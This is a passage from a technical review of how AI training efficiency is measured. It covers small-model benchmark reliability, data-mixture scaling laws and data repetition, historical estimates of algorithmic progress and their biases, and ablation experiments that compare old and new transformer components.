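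Heineman and colleagues explain much of this difference with two measurements. A benchmark's signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. If models trained on 25 corpora score between 30% and 42%, and a model's score typically varies by 0.6 points from one checkpoint to the next, the signal is 20 times the noise. If the score varies by 3 points, the ratio is only 4, and comparing final checkpoints could easily put several corpora in the wrong order. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio accounted for about 63% of its variation between benchmarks.

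Scoring the benchmark in bits per byte raised the ratio the most. Bits per byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A small model may fail every programming problem and still give the correct solutions a higher probability after training on one corpus than on another. The table shows how often models with 150 million parameters ranked a pair of corpora in the same order as models with 1 billion.

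| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 74% | 95% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73% | 73% |
| MBPP (programming) | 68% | 95% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 60% | 62% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55% | 80% |
| Minerva MATH (competition maths) | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46% | 77% |

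These figures probably overstate the improvement for maths, because they compare bits per byte in small and large models, whereas a developer wants to know which large model will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models can predict this, using a similar measure based on probabilities. Probabilities from small models predicted which corpus would give higher accuracy on programming about 80% of the time, but did barely better than chance on two maths benchmarks. The maths predictions were right more than 80% of the time only when the team also judged the large models by probability.

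Heineman and colleagues also found two improvements that need less compute. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%, with no extra training. Keeping only the 16 of 57 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy on MMLU by 2.6 points. They suggest that a low ratio may also indicate faulty questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with many known errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About 7 would be expected there by chance, so this evidence is weak.

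### Why a shared learning rate can reverse the ranking

To compare datasets fairly, researchers usually train all their small models with the same settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that the best settings depend on the data, and that a developer will tune the large model to whichever corpus it chooses. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and on a version of DCLM with stricter deduplication. The original did better on both loss and benchmarks at one learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both at a slightly higher rate.

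A single training step shows how this can happen. With a learning rate of η (eta), one step lowers the loss on the test text by about

ηa − ½η²b

Here a measures how well the update's direction suits the test text, and b measures how soon larger steps overshoot. For example, corpus A might have a = 1 and b = 10, and corpus B might have a = 0.9 and b = 8.5.

| Learning rate | Fall in loss with A | Fall in loss with B |
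|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 |
| 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.0475 |
| 0.15 | 0.0375 | 0.0394 |

Corpus A is better when models are trained on each corpus at its best learning rate, which is about 0.1 for both. A developer who tested them at 0.15 would choose B.

Tuning the settings for every corpus would solve the problem, but it takes many runs, especially since small models are sensitive to their settings. To avoid this tuning, Wang and colleagues propose training every small model with a very low learning rate, around 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ instead of a more typical 3 × 10⁻⁴. The η² term then becomes negligible, and the ranking depends almost entirely on a.

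They tested the remedy on 23 data recipes: ten mixtures of sources from The Pile (a large collection of web pages, papers, code and other text), six levels of quality filtering, four levels of deduplication and three existing corpora. They tuned the larger models, which had up to 1 billion parameters, separately for each recipe. The project took more than 20,000 training runs. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at the usual learning rates, but at the very low ones it was above 0.92 for all three families of small model. A developer who used the usual rates and retested only the top few recipes at full size could end up with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available.

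This is strong evidence within the range tested, but it doesn't guarantee that the remedy works for every pair of corpora. Wang and colleagues proved that a low learning rate preserves the right order in random-feature models, which are much simpler than transformers. In the one-step example, the remedy would fail if b were 4 for corpus B, because B would then be the better corpus after tuning but a tiny learning rate would still favour A. Training at a low rate also mostly measures how closely a corpus resembles the test text. The test text for loss and ten of the recipes came from The Pile, which may have made the ranking easier to predict. However, the correlations also improved on nearly all the benchmarks.

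The result also affects how to read *DataDecide*, which used the same settings for every corpus at a given model size. Its figure of 80% describes how well small models predict large ones whose settings have not been tuned to their data. The figure for tuned models could be higher or lower.

### Fitted laws for data mixtures

Most training corpora combine several sources, so a developer has to choose a data mixture, meaning the share of tokens that comes from each source. There are far too many possible mixtures to test them all, even with small models. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, added a term for the mixture to Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law:

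L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + C₂h₂^γ₂ + … + Cₖh\_k^γₖ) + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

The h's are the shares of the k sources and add up to 1. The C's and γ's are fitted constants that describe how much each source helps the model predict a particular target text. The developer fits the law to small runs with various mixtures, then calculates which shares give the lowest predicted loss. If there are several target texts, the developer fits a separate law to each and minimises the sum of the predicted losses.

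In this additive law, the mixture's effect on the loss doesn't depend on model size. If moving a tenth of the tokens from web pages to books lowers a small model's loss by 0.03, it lowers a large model's loss by 0.03 too, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. In a second version, the joint law, A and B also depend on the shares, so the best mixture can change as the model grows.

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on mixtures of seven sources. They then predicted the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. These are the average errors, as a percentage of the actual loss:

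| Target text | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| GitHub (code) | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| Scientific papers | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |
| Average | 1.39% | 1.30% |

An average error above 1% is large enough to hide a useful gain in compute, but it doesn't change which mixture is best if it affects all mixtures equally. A more relevant test is therefore whether the recommended mixture performs best at full size. The team trained four 7-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each. The mixture that the additive law recommended for low average loss across the seven sources scored 32% on MMLU, compared with 30% for equal shares and 25% for the sources' natural proportions. Another mixture, chosen for low loss on a small, high-quality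 dataset called OpenHermes, scored 37%. Differences on most of the other benchmarks were 3 points or less. In this test, the choice of target text mattered at least as much as having a law to optimise.

The fitting runs used about four times as much compute as one of the 7-billion-parameter runs, although Shukor and colleagues later found that 10 to 20 mixtures were enough for a good fit. For a simpler regression, *Olmix* (2026) recommends at least 3(m + 1) small runs for m sources, or at least 24 for seven sources.

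Other work suggests that the best mixture does change with scale. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted a different law to models with 200 million parameters and used it to choose a mixture for a model with 700 million. That mixture gave a lower loss than either the small models' best mixture or the one from the additive law. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), very small models also become inaccurate at predicting the best mixture when a developer wants to optimise for maths and code as well, because they haven't trained enough to learn those skills.

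A developer can sometimes avoid small models altogether. *MergeMix* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large model that has finished pretraining and trains one copy briefly on each type of data. It then averages the copies' parameters, weighting each copy by its data type's share of a mixture, to approximate a model trained on that mixture. Four copies trained on 5 billion tokens each replaced ten trial runs of 200 billion tokens each, a hundredfold reduction in training tokens. The resulting ranking of mixtures had a correlation above 0.9 with the ranking from real training. The averaged and trained models are nearly equivalent when the parameters have changed little from a shared starting point, so the method suits mid-training but can't choose the data for pretraining from scratch.

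### When the small run repeats less data

Shukor and colleagues assume in their laws that no source runs out, but high-quality text is scarce and a long run has to repeat it. If a run uses T tokens and takes a share h of them from a source of n tokens, it goes through that source T × h/n times. A shorter run with the same mixture repeats the source less, so a mixture with a large share of that source looks better in the shorter run than it will in the full run.

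Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured this effect by mixing WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles with 117 million tokens, with FineWeb, a large web corpus. Their full run had 3.74 billion tokens. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture was 15% WikiText and 85% FineWeb. The remedy is to shrink the scarce source by the same factor as the run:

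| Run | Total tokens | WikiText available | WikiText tokens used, at a 15% share | Passes through WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 3.74 billion | 117 million | 561 million | 4.8 |
| One-sixteenth run, all of WikiText | 234 million | 117 million | 35 million | 0.3 |
| One-sixteenth run, one-sixteenth of WikiText | 234 million | 7.3 million | 35 million | 4.8 |

Without downsampling, the short runs favoured a mixture of 100% WikiText, which the full run would have repeated 32 times. With downsampling, the recommended WikiText share was within 10 percentage points of the best share. The table gives the error in the recommended share for each model size, again using runs of one-sixteenth the length.

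| Parameters | Error without downsampling | Error with downsampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 25 points | 55 points |
| 124 million | 65 points | 20 points |
| 345 million | 75 points | 10 points |
| 757 million | 75 points | 5 points |
| 1.17 billion | 85 points | 10 points |

Abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, gave similar results. The remedy failed for the smallest model because that model did best with about 24 passes through WikiText, and one-sixteenth of the dataset gave it too little distinct text to learn from.

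A developer can also leave WikiText whole, run tests at several lengths and extrapolate the trend in the best share. With two lengths, this reduced the error for the largest model from 85 points to 9, about as good as downsampling. But testing each mixture then used 19% of the full run's tokens, about three times the 6% used with downsampling. Extrapolating from three or four lengths was more accurate than downsampling but used 44% or 94% of the full run's tokens. Mixtures of three sources also needed tests at more than one length. For the 757-million-parameter model, tests at two lengths with downsampling were enough to find the best mixture, while tests at one length led to a mixture with too much web text.

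All of these tests used the same model for the short and full runs. Matching the number of passes isn't enough when the full run also uses a bigger model, because larger models tend to do best with fewer passes. The 757-million and 1.17-billion-parameter models did best with about 5, compared with 24 for the smallest. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports a reversal over a much smaller range of model sizes. On text derived from Wikipedia, a 35-million-parameter model had a lower loss with 36 passes than with 24, but an 80-million-parameter model had a loss 0.139 lower with 24 passes than with 36.

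Some newer scaling laws account for repeated data. *InfoLaw* (2026) fits one to models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and it still predicts the losses of larger models in cases where the usual scaling law is inaccurate. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) used more than 2,000 runs to fit a law that predicts loss from model size, the amount of scarce text and its share of the mixture. The best number of passes over the scarce text reached 15 to 20, whereas repeating a single source usually starts to bring diminishing returns after about four. The scarce text could be repeated more often because the plentiful general text in the mixture kept the model learning.

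## Estimates of efficiency gains from historical model records

Experiments like these measure the effect of one choice at a time. To estimate how fast whole training recipes improve from year to year, researchers have mostly used records of models that developers have already trained, which is cheaper than running new experiments. For each model, they need a release date, a measure of performance and an estimate of training compute. They then work out how much less compute later models needed to reach the same performance. Published estimates of this efficiency gain range from under 2 times to 60 times a year.

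### Two ways to measure progress

The simplest method is to track the least compute used to reach a fixed level of capability. A researcher picks a benchmark score, lists each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to the logarithm of compute over time. If the record was 10²⁴ FLOP in January 2023, 2 × 10²³ in January 2024 and 4 × 10²² in January 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of 5 each year. This method requires no theory of how compute produces capability. But few models set a record at any one score, so a line may rest on two or three points, and one bad estimate of a model's compute can change its slope.

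The alternative is to fit a scaling law with a term for time. Ho and colleagues did this in their 2024 study of language models by putting effective parameters and effective data into Hoffmann and colleagues' law:

L = E + A/(N × e^(pt))ᵃ + B/(D × e^(qt))ᵇ

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate p + q, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every 0.693/(p + q) years. If p + q is 1.04, the halving time is 8 months, and the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year.

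This method can use every model in the record, including those that no later model matched. But the researcher has to assume that all developers have equally good recipes at any given date and that a gain is the same size at every scale.

### From image classifiers to language models

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured progress in image recognition by retraining well-known open-source models. By 2019, matching AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute than training AlexNet had. The compute needed fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, halving about every 15 months. They also reported a faster gain in translation, which Ho and colleagues cite. A transformer from 2017 matched a translation model from 2014 with 61 times less compute, a reduction by a factor of 3.9 a year.

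In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu studied image recognition by fitting a scaling law with a time term. They found that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every 9 months, which is a 2.5-fold efficiency gain per year. Their 95% interval for the halving time was 4 to 25 months, or a yearly gain of between 8-fold and 1.4-fold.

Ho and colleagues then applied the same approach to language. They collected the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on two sets of Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version drops the irreducible loss E, which they could not estimate reliably from their data. It gives a halving time of 8.4 months, or an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year.

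The central estimate is fairly stable, but the upper limit on the yearly gain depends heavily on the data and the formula. The original preprint gives an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten best versions of the formula, the central estimate hardly moved, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 1.6 to 256 times a year. Epoch AI now lists the study's estimate as 3 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64, calculated from updated data. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, also found a bug in the code, but fixing it changed little.

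Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies that training recipes came to need about 22,000 times less compute. Ho and colleagues did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, because nobody in 2014 trained a model large enough for the comparison. Developers also adopted better recipes and used more compute at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

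The later studies measure capability with benchmarks instead of loss, so they can include some of the gains from post-training. The difficulty is that the best models approach full marks on most benchmarks within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They predicted each score from the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. They then assumed that

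capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

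That estimate depends on twelve Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the intervals for the three families span 1 to 50. Estimating k instead from every model with a known training compute lowers the rate to 2.7 times a year. This is probably too low, because later models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so the estimate of k includes some of the benefit of the recipes. A regression on compute and release date together gives 20 times a year (95% interval 7 to 40). Tracing gives a median of 10 times a year, with results between 2 and 400 at different capability levels.

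Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Whitfill and colleagues calculated

growth in efficiency = (growth in time horizon)/s − growth in compute

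where s is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more compute with the same recipe. They put s at about 0.45, based on Llama 3.1 and the Qwen 2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. For a rough illustration, suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months and compute grows 4 times a year. In natural logarithms these are growth rates of 1.19 and 1.39. Efficiency then grows at 1.19/0.454 − 1.39 = 1.23, or 3.4 times a year.

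Their own estimate from METR's data is a 3.5-fold efficiency gain per year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 37. The calculation subtracts one large number from another, so a small error in s changes the result a lot. In the illustration, raising s from 0.40 to 0.50 lowers the gain from 4.9-fold to 2.7-fold per year.

The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to track how the minimum compute needed to reach various scores fell on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The median rate across the score levels was 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the logarithms, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gave about 60-fold. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from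 one score level, where compute appeared to fall about 30,000-fold a year. Without it, the weighted average would be about 25-fold. Scher guessed that the rate for the following year would be 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fitted a regression to 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and allowed each major developer its own level of efficiency. Progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first third of the period and the last. The midpoints of those thirds are about 1.6 years apart, so this is roughly a factor of 3.5 per year. However, the regression places the whole gain between the first and middle thirds and none after that,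 so the yearly figure shouldn't be given much weight.

Anson Ho reviewed most of this evidence in the February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI and guessed that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, counting all training compute, including post-training. Ho gave an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold and suggested that the guess might change from day to day.

| Source | Design | Period | Fall in compute needed, per year | Interval |
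|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Tracing, image classifiers | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | Not available |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Scaling law with time term, image classifiers | Up to 2022 | 2.5 times | 1.4–8 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with time term, language-model loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 (95%), later 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, k from Llama families | Up to 2025 | 6 times | 1–50 across families |
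| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, regression | Up to 2025 | 20 times | 7–40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, tracing | Up to 2025 | 10 times (median) | 2–400 across levels |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon growth, less compute growth | 2019–2025 | 3.5 times | 1.9–37 (95%) |
| MIRI (Scher) | Tracing, benchmark index | 2023–2025 | 16 times (median) or 60 (weighted mean) | 2–200 (80%) around an overall guess of 20 |
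| Mertens and colleagues | Regression with developer effects | 2022–2025 | About 3.5 times | Not available |
| Anson Ho | Judgement from the literature | Recent years | 10 times | 2–50 (80%) |

The share of recent progress that comes from efficiency depends on which estimate we use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year. If efficiency improves by a factor of 2.8 a year, it accounts for about 39% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. If it improves by a factor of 10 a year, it accounts for 59%.

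Ho's main argument that training efficiency improves at least severalfold a year is that different methods all give a rate that high. Ho also compares two models directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, which suggests a two- to fivefold gain a year. However, the studies can share errors, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Several rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates, and two take their compute slope from some of the same Llama models.

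*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of about 3 a year, but this estimate is based on the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Training a small model for longer lowers that price but raises training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this figure as the main input to a pooled estimate of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The pooled estimate suits that paper's purpose, which is to estimate how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, but it isn't directly comparable with the training estimates in the table.

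### Whether better developers use more compute

The fitted laws assume that recipes differ only by date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some developers have better recipes than others, and that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their recipes work. To show what this does to the estimates, Whitfill considers only the data term of the law and sets the irreducible loss to zero:

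ln L = ln B − b ln D − bqt − bu

The new quantity, u, is how far a developer's recipe is ahead of the average for its date. The researcher can't observe it.

Suppose that developers with better recipes also use more data. Their models have a lower loss because of both, but the fit attributes the whole reduction to data, so the estimate of b is too high. Because datasets have grown over the years, the fit then attributes too much of the historical improvement to data and underestimates the progress from better recipes.

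The bias can also go the other way. A developer with a very good recipe may beat its competitors with a modest dataset and have no reason to pay for more. Better recipes are then correlated with smaller datasets, which makes the estimate of b too low and the estimate of progress too high.

Whitfill simulated both cases, using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study and a true growth rate of 45% a year in effective data. The fit gave a growth rate of 16.5% when the correlation between recipe quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much recipes vary within a year, which Whitfill had to assume.

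According to the note, Ho and colleagues' fit may overstate the growth rate ninefold. Their fit gives a b of about 0.04, while experiments with a fixed recipe give about 0.37. The logarithmic growth rate has b in its denominator, so correcting b alone would divide the rate by nine. If the same correction held for parameters as well as data, progress of 3 times a year (a rate of 1.10) would shrink to 1.13 times a year (a rate of 0.12). That is a 13% annual improvement, which is very little by the standards of the field.

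Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and there are good reasons to doubt the full correction. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the sizes of the models in their dataset. Their preferred formula also omits irreducible loss, which lowers b even if nothing else is wrong. In the earlier example of a 1-billion-parameter model, only 0.89 of the 2.58 loss is reducible, or about a third. If the reducible part falls by a given percentage, the total falls by only about a third of that percentage, so a b of 0.37 would appear as roughly 0.13. But the time term in the numerator shrinks in the same way, so the effect should largely cancel out of the growth rate. Ho and colleagues did find that including the irreducible loss, E, made little difference to the halving time. The missing irreducible loss therefore accounts for perhaps a factor of three of the gap in b without implying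 any error in the rate of progress. The rest of the gap could still reflect selection.

Mertens and colleagues' regression addresses part of the problem by separating lasting differences between developers from progress over time. They estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. After adjusting for these differences, they still find progress shared across developers. But efficiency also varies among models from the same developer, with a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A developer may well choose its best recipe for its largest run, and a regression on past releases can't rule that out. To address this, Whitfill prefers experiments in which the researcher assigns the recipe and the compute.

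### Hidden compute and inflated scores

Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their training compute. Some studies leave these models out, which can bias a traced line in either direction. If a missing model reached a score early with little compute, the true line starts lower and falls more slowly than the measured one, but if it reached the score later with very little compute, the true line is steeper. Other studies use outside guesses of the missing compute figures. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without 16 such models and reached the same broad conclusions. Scher tried several rules for deciding which compute estimates to trust, and most gave rates between 10 and 100 times a year. That range supports a high rate of catch-up on this index but is too wide to give a precise figure.

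Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can inflate estimates of efficiency gains. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. A record that lists only DistilBERT's own training shows a gain of more than 30 times, but a developer who also had to train the teacher would use about 3% more compute than for the teacher alone. Counting only the student's compute is reasonable for a follower who can use somebody else's model as the teacher, but misleading for a developer at the frontier, who has no stronger model to learn from.

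Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper leaves out distilled models for this reason and finds an efficiency gain of 6 times a year. With those models included, the estimate is about 5. This suggests that distillation isn't responsible for most of the measured progress, but the test is weak because the version with distilled models also adds a Qwen family to the estimate of k. Developers also often don't reveal whether they used distillation, and many recent models were trained partly on synthetic text from other models. Anson Ho thinks even a frontier model, OpenAI's o3, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

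Scores can also rise because developers train for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this in 2025 by splitting recent benchmarks into those that a leading developer had publicly reported and those that none had. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported ones, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the frontier. The difference was not statistically significant, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced a difference as large.

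A gap of 0.12 units is small compared with several years of progress, but it would matter over a short period. With a k of 0.168, it corresponds to a factor of e^(0.12/0.168), or about 2, in compute. If the whole gap appeared within one year, a true threefold gain would look sixfold. Constant inflation does not affect the rate, because it raises old and new scores equally. The test would also miss targeting that improves scores on both groups, such as heavy training on exam-style questions. Anson Ho gives this objection modest weight, because newer models do generalize to some extent beyond the tests.

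The missing data on post-training compute is harder to address. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study avoids the problem by covering only pretraining. The benchmark studies include the improvement from post-training but usually not the compute it used, because developers seldom disclose it. If a model's listed compute is 10²⁵ FLOP and reinforcement learning used another 10²⁵, the model appears twice as efficient as it is. The omission hardly matters for older models, whose fine-tuning used little compute, but it matters more for reasoning models.

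Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the first of them had an advantage equivalent to about 10 times more training compute on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some of that advantage comes from the extra compute at answer time, so it shifts compute from training to use. Studies that record only training compute count the whole advantage as an efficiency gain.

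### Why catching up can outpace the frontier

Tracing measures catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is how much more capable a better recipe makes the best model at the same compute. It is harder to measure because nobody trains a model with last year's recipe at this year's full scale for comparison.

Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers can learn from the leader's papers and model outputs. Developers at the frontier lack much of this help. If the strongest existing model was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) can reproduce its abilities with less compute. But, as Anson Ho points out, distillation doesn't give a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP a stronger model.

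For example, suppose catch-up cuts the compute needed to match an existing model 20-fold a year, while frontier training recipes become 3 times as efficient each year. If the first model with some new ability took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a follower can match it a year later with 5 × 10²⁴. The leader, again using 10²⁶ FLOP, gets a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ with the old recipe. Using the catch-up rate to forecast the leader's next model would overstate its effective compute almost sevenfold.

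Estimates of catch-up gains are also too high when the first model to reach a given level of performance used more compute than it needed. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. The gap plainly reflects a difference between the two developers' training recipes, since neither developer could have improved that much in a month. Smaller gaps of this kind are harder to spot and can still make a trend line steeper.

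Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which rose almost 5,000-fold between the best model in their first period and the best in their last. Better recipes mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score (15% after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold. Including smaller developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. If both falls took the 2.2 years from January 2023 to the end of the data, the compute needed fell about 6-fold a year among major developers and 60-fold a year when smaller ones are included. Much of the disagreement over catch-up may therefore reflect differences in which developers' models are included. Small developers may have found recipes that need much less compute, or some may have tuned their models for the benchmark.

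The frontier half of this contrast is less secure. It depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which looks too high. The ranges that Denain and Wu used to estimate its cost go up to 100,000 H100s running for 165 days. Even with every chip at its full 16-bit speed, that allows only about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used less compute than the outside estimate, better recipes would have to explain more of its performance. Compute remained the largest factor when Mertens and colleagues dropped the models with outside estimates, so the direction of the result probably stands.

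Forecasting the best model's abilities requires the frontier rate, while a government that wants to know who else could soon build a dangerous model needs the catch-up rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of 3 to 60 times a year and warns that regulators who rely on compute thresholds would have to keep lowering them. After three years, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ at the lower rate and 4.6 × 10²⁰ at the higher one. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could complete the smaller run in about two weeks. Extending the higher rate over three years would be unwise, however, because five of the nine lines behind Scher's average cover less than a year.

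## Experiments that retrain old and new recipes side by side

Researchers can't tell from historical records why later models needed less compute, because architectures, data, budgets and developers all changed together. They can separate these causes by training an old recipe and a new one from scratch, with the same compute and the same tests. Such experiments have found slower progress than most of the historical estimates. Where researchers measured the efficiency gain directly, it was a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year. But the experiments all used small models, so they may have missed gains that appear only at larger scales.

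### Putting old components into a new transformer

Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped in an older version of one component at a time. They tuned the learning rate for each model, then compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of about 200), the lowest loss that all of them reached.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
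|---|---|
| Normalization after each block → before it | 1.87 |
| SGD, an older optimizer → AdamW | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal → rotary encoding of word order | 1.44 |
| GeLU → SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm → RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | 1.09 |
| Older learning rate schedule → cosine decay | Under 1.05 |

The combined gain was smaller than the product of the individual gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with the old activation function, normalization, word-order encoding and schedule. If the individual gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one. It was actually 1.33 times as efficient on their fitted curves, or 2.7 times when comparing single runs. Similarly, the modern transformer should have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9.

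Testing one old component in a modern recipe can exaggerate how much its replacement contributed, because the rest of the recipe wasn't designed for the old component. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably do worse than it did in the Model T.

They then included estimates from other papers for changes that they couldn't easily test: factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. This brings the total gain to a factor of about 76. The historical trend that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024 implies a factor of 22,000, almost 300 times as much.

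In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains depend on size. They trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
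| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (attention heads share stored data) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The paper calls the first three changes compute-independent and the last two compute-dependent. The gains from the last two did increase with model size, but the combined gain from the three supposedly independent changes fell by almost half. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and one result looks wrong. The paper reports a gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model, but the loss was 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give a gain above 1.

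### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the missing gain appears only in larger models. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, then fitted a scaling law to each. The modern and retro transformers had nearly the same exponent (0.093 and 0.089), so the newer components gave a roughly constant gain. The LSTM's exponent was 0.067, so only the switch from LSTMs to transformers gave a gain that grows with compute.

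Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the compute used for a typical notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM → retro transformer, sized by Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan and colleagues' rule → Hoffmann and colleagues' rule | 3.7 | 16% |
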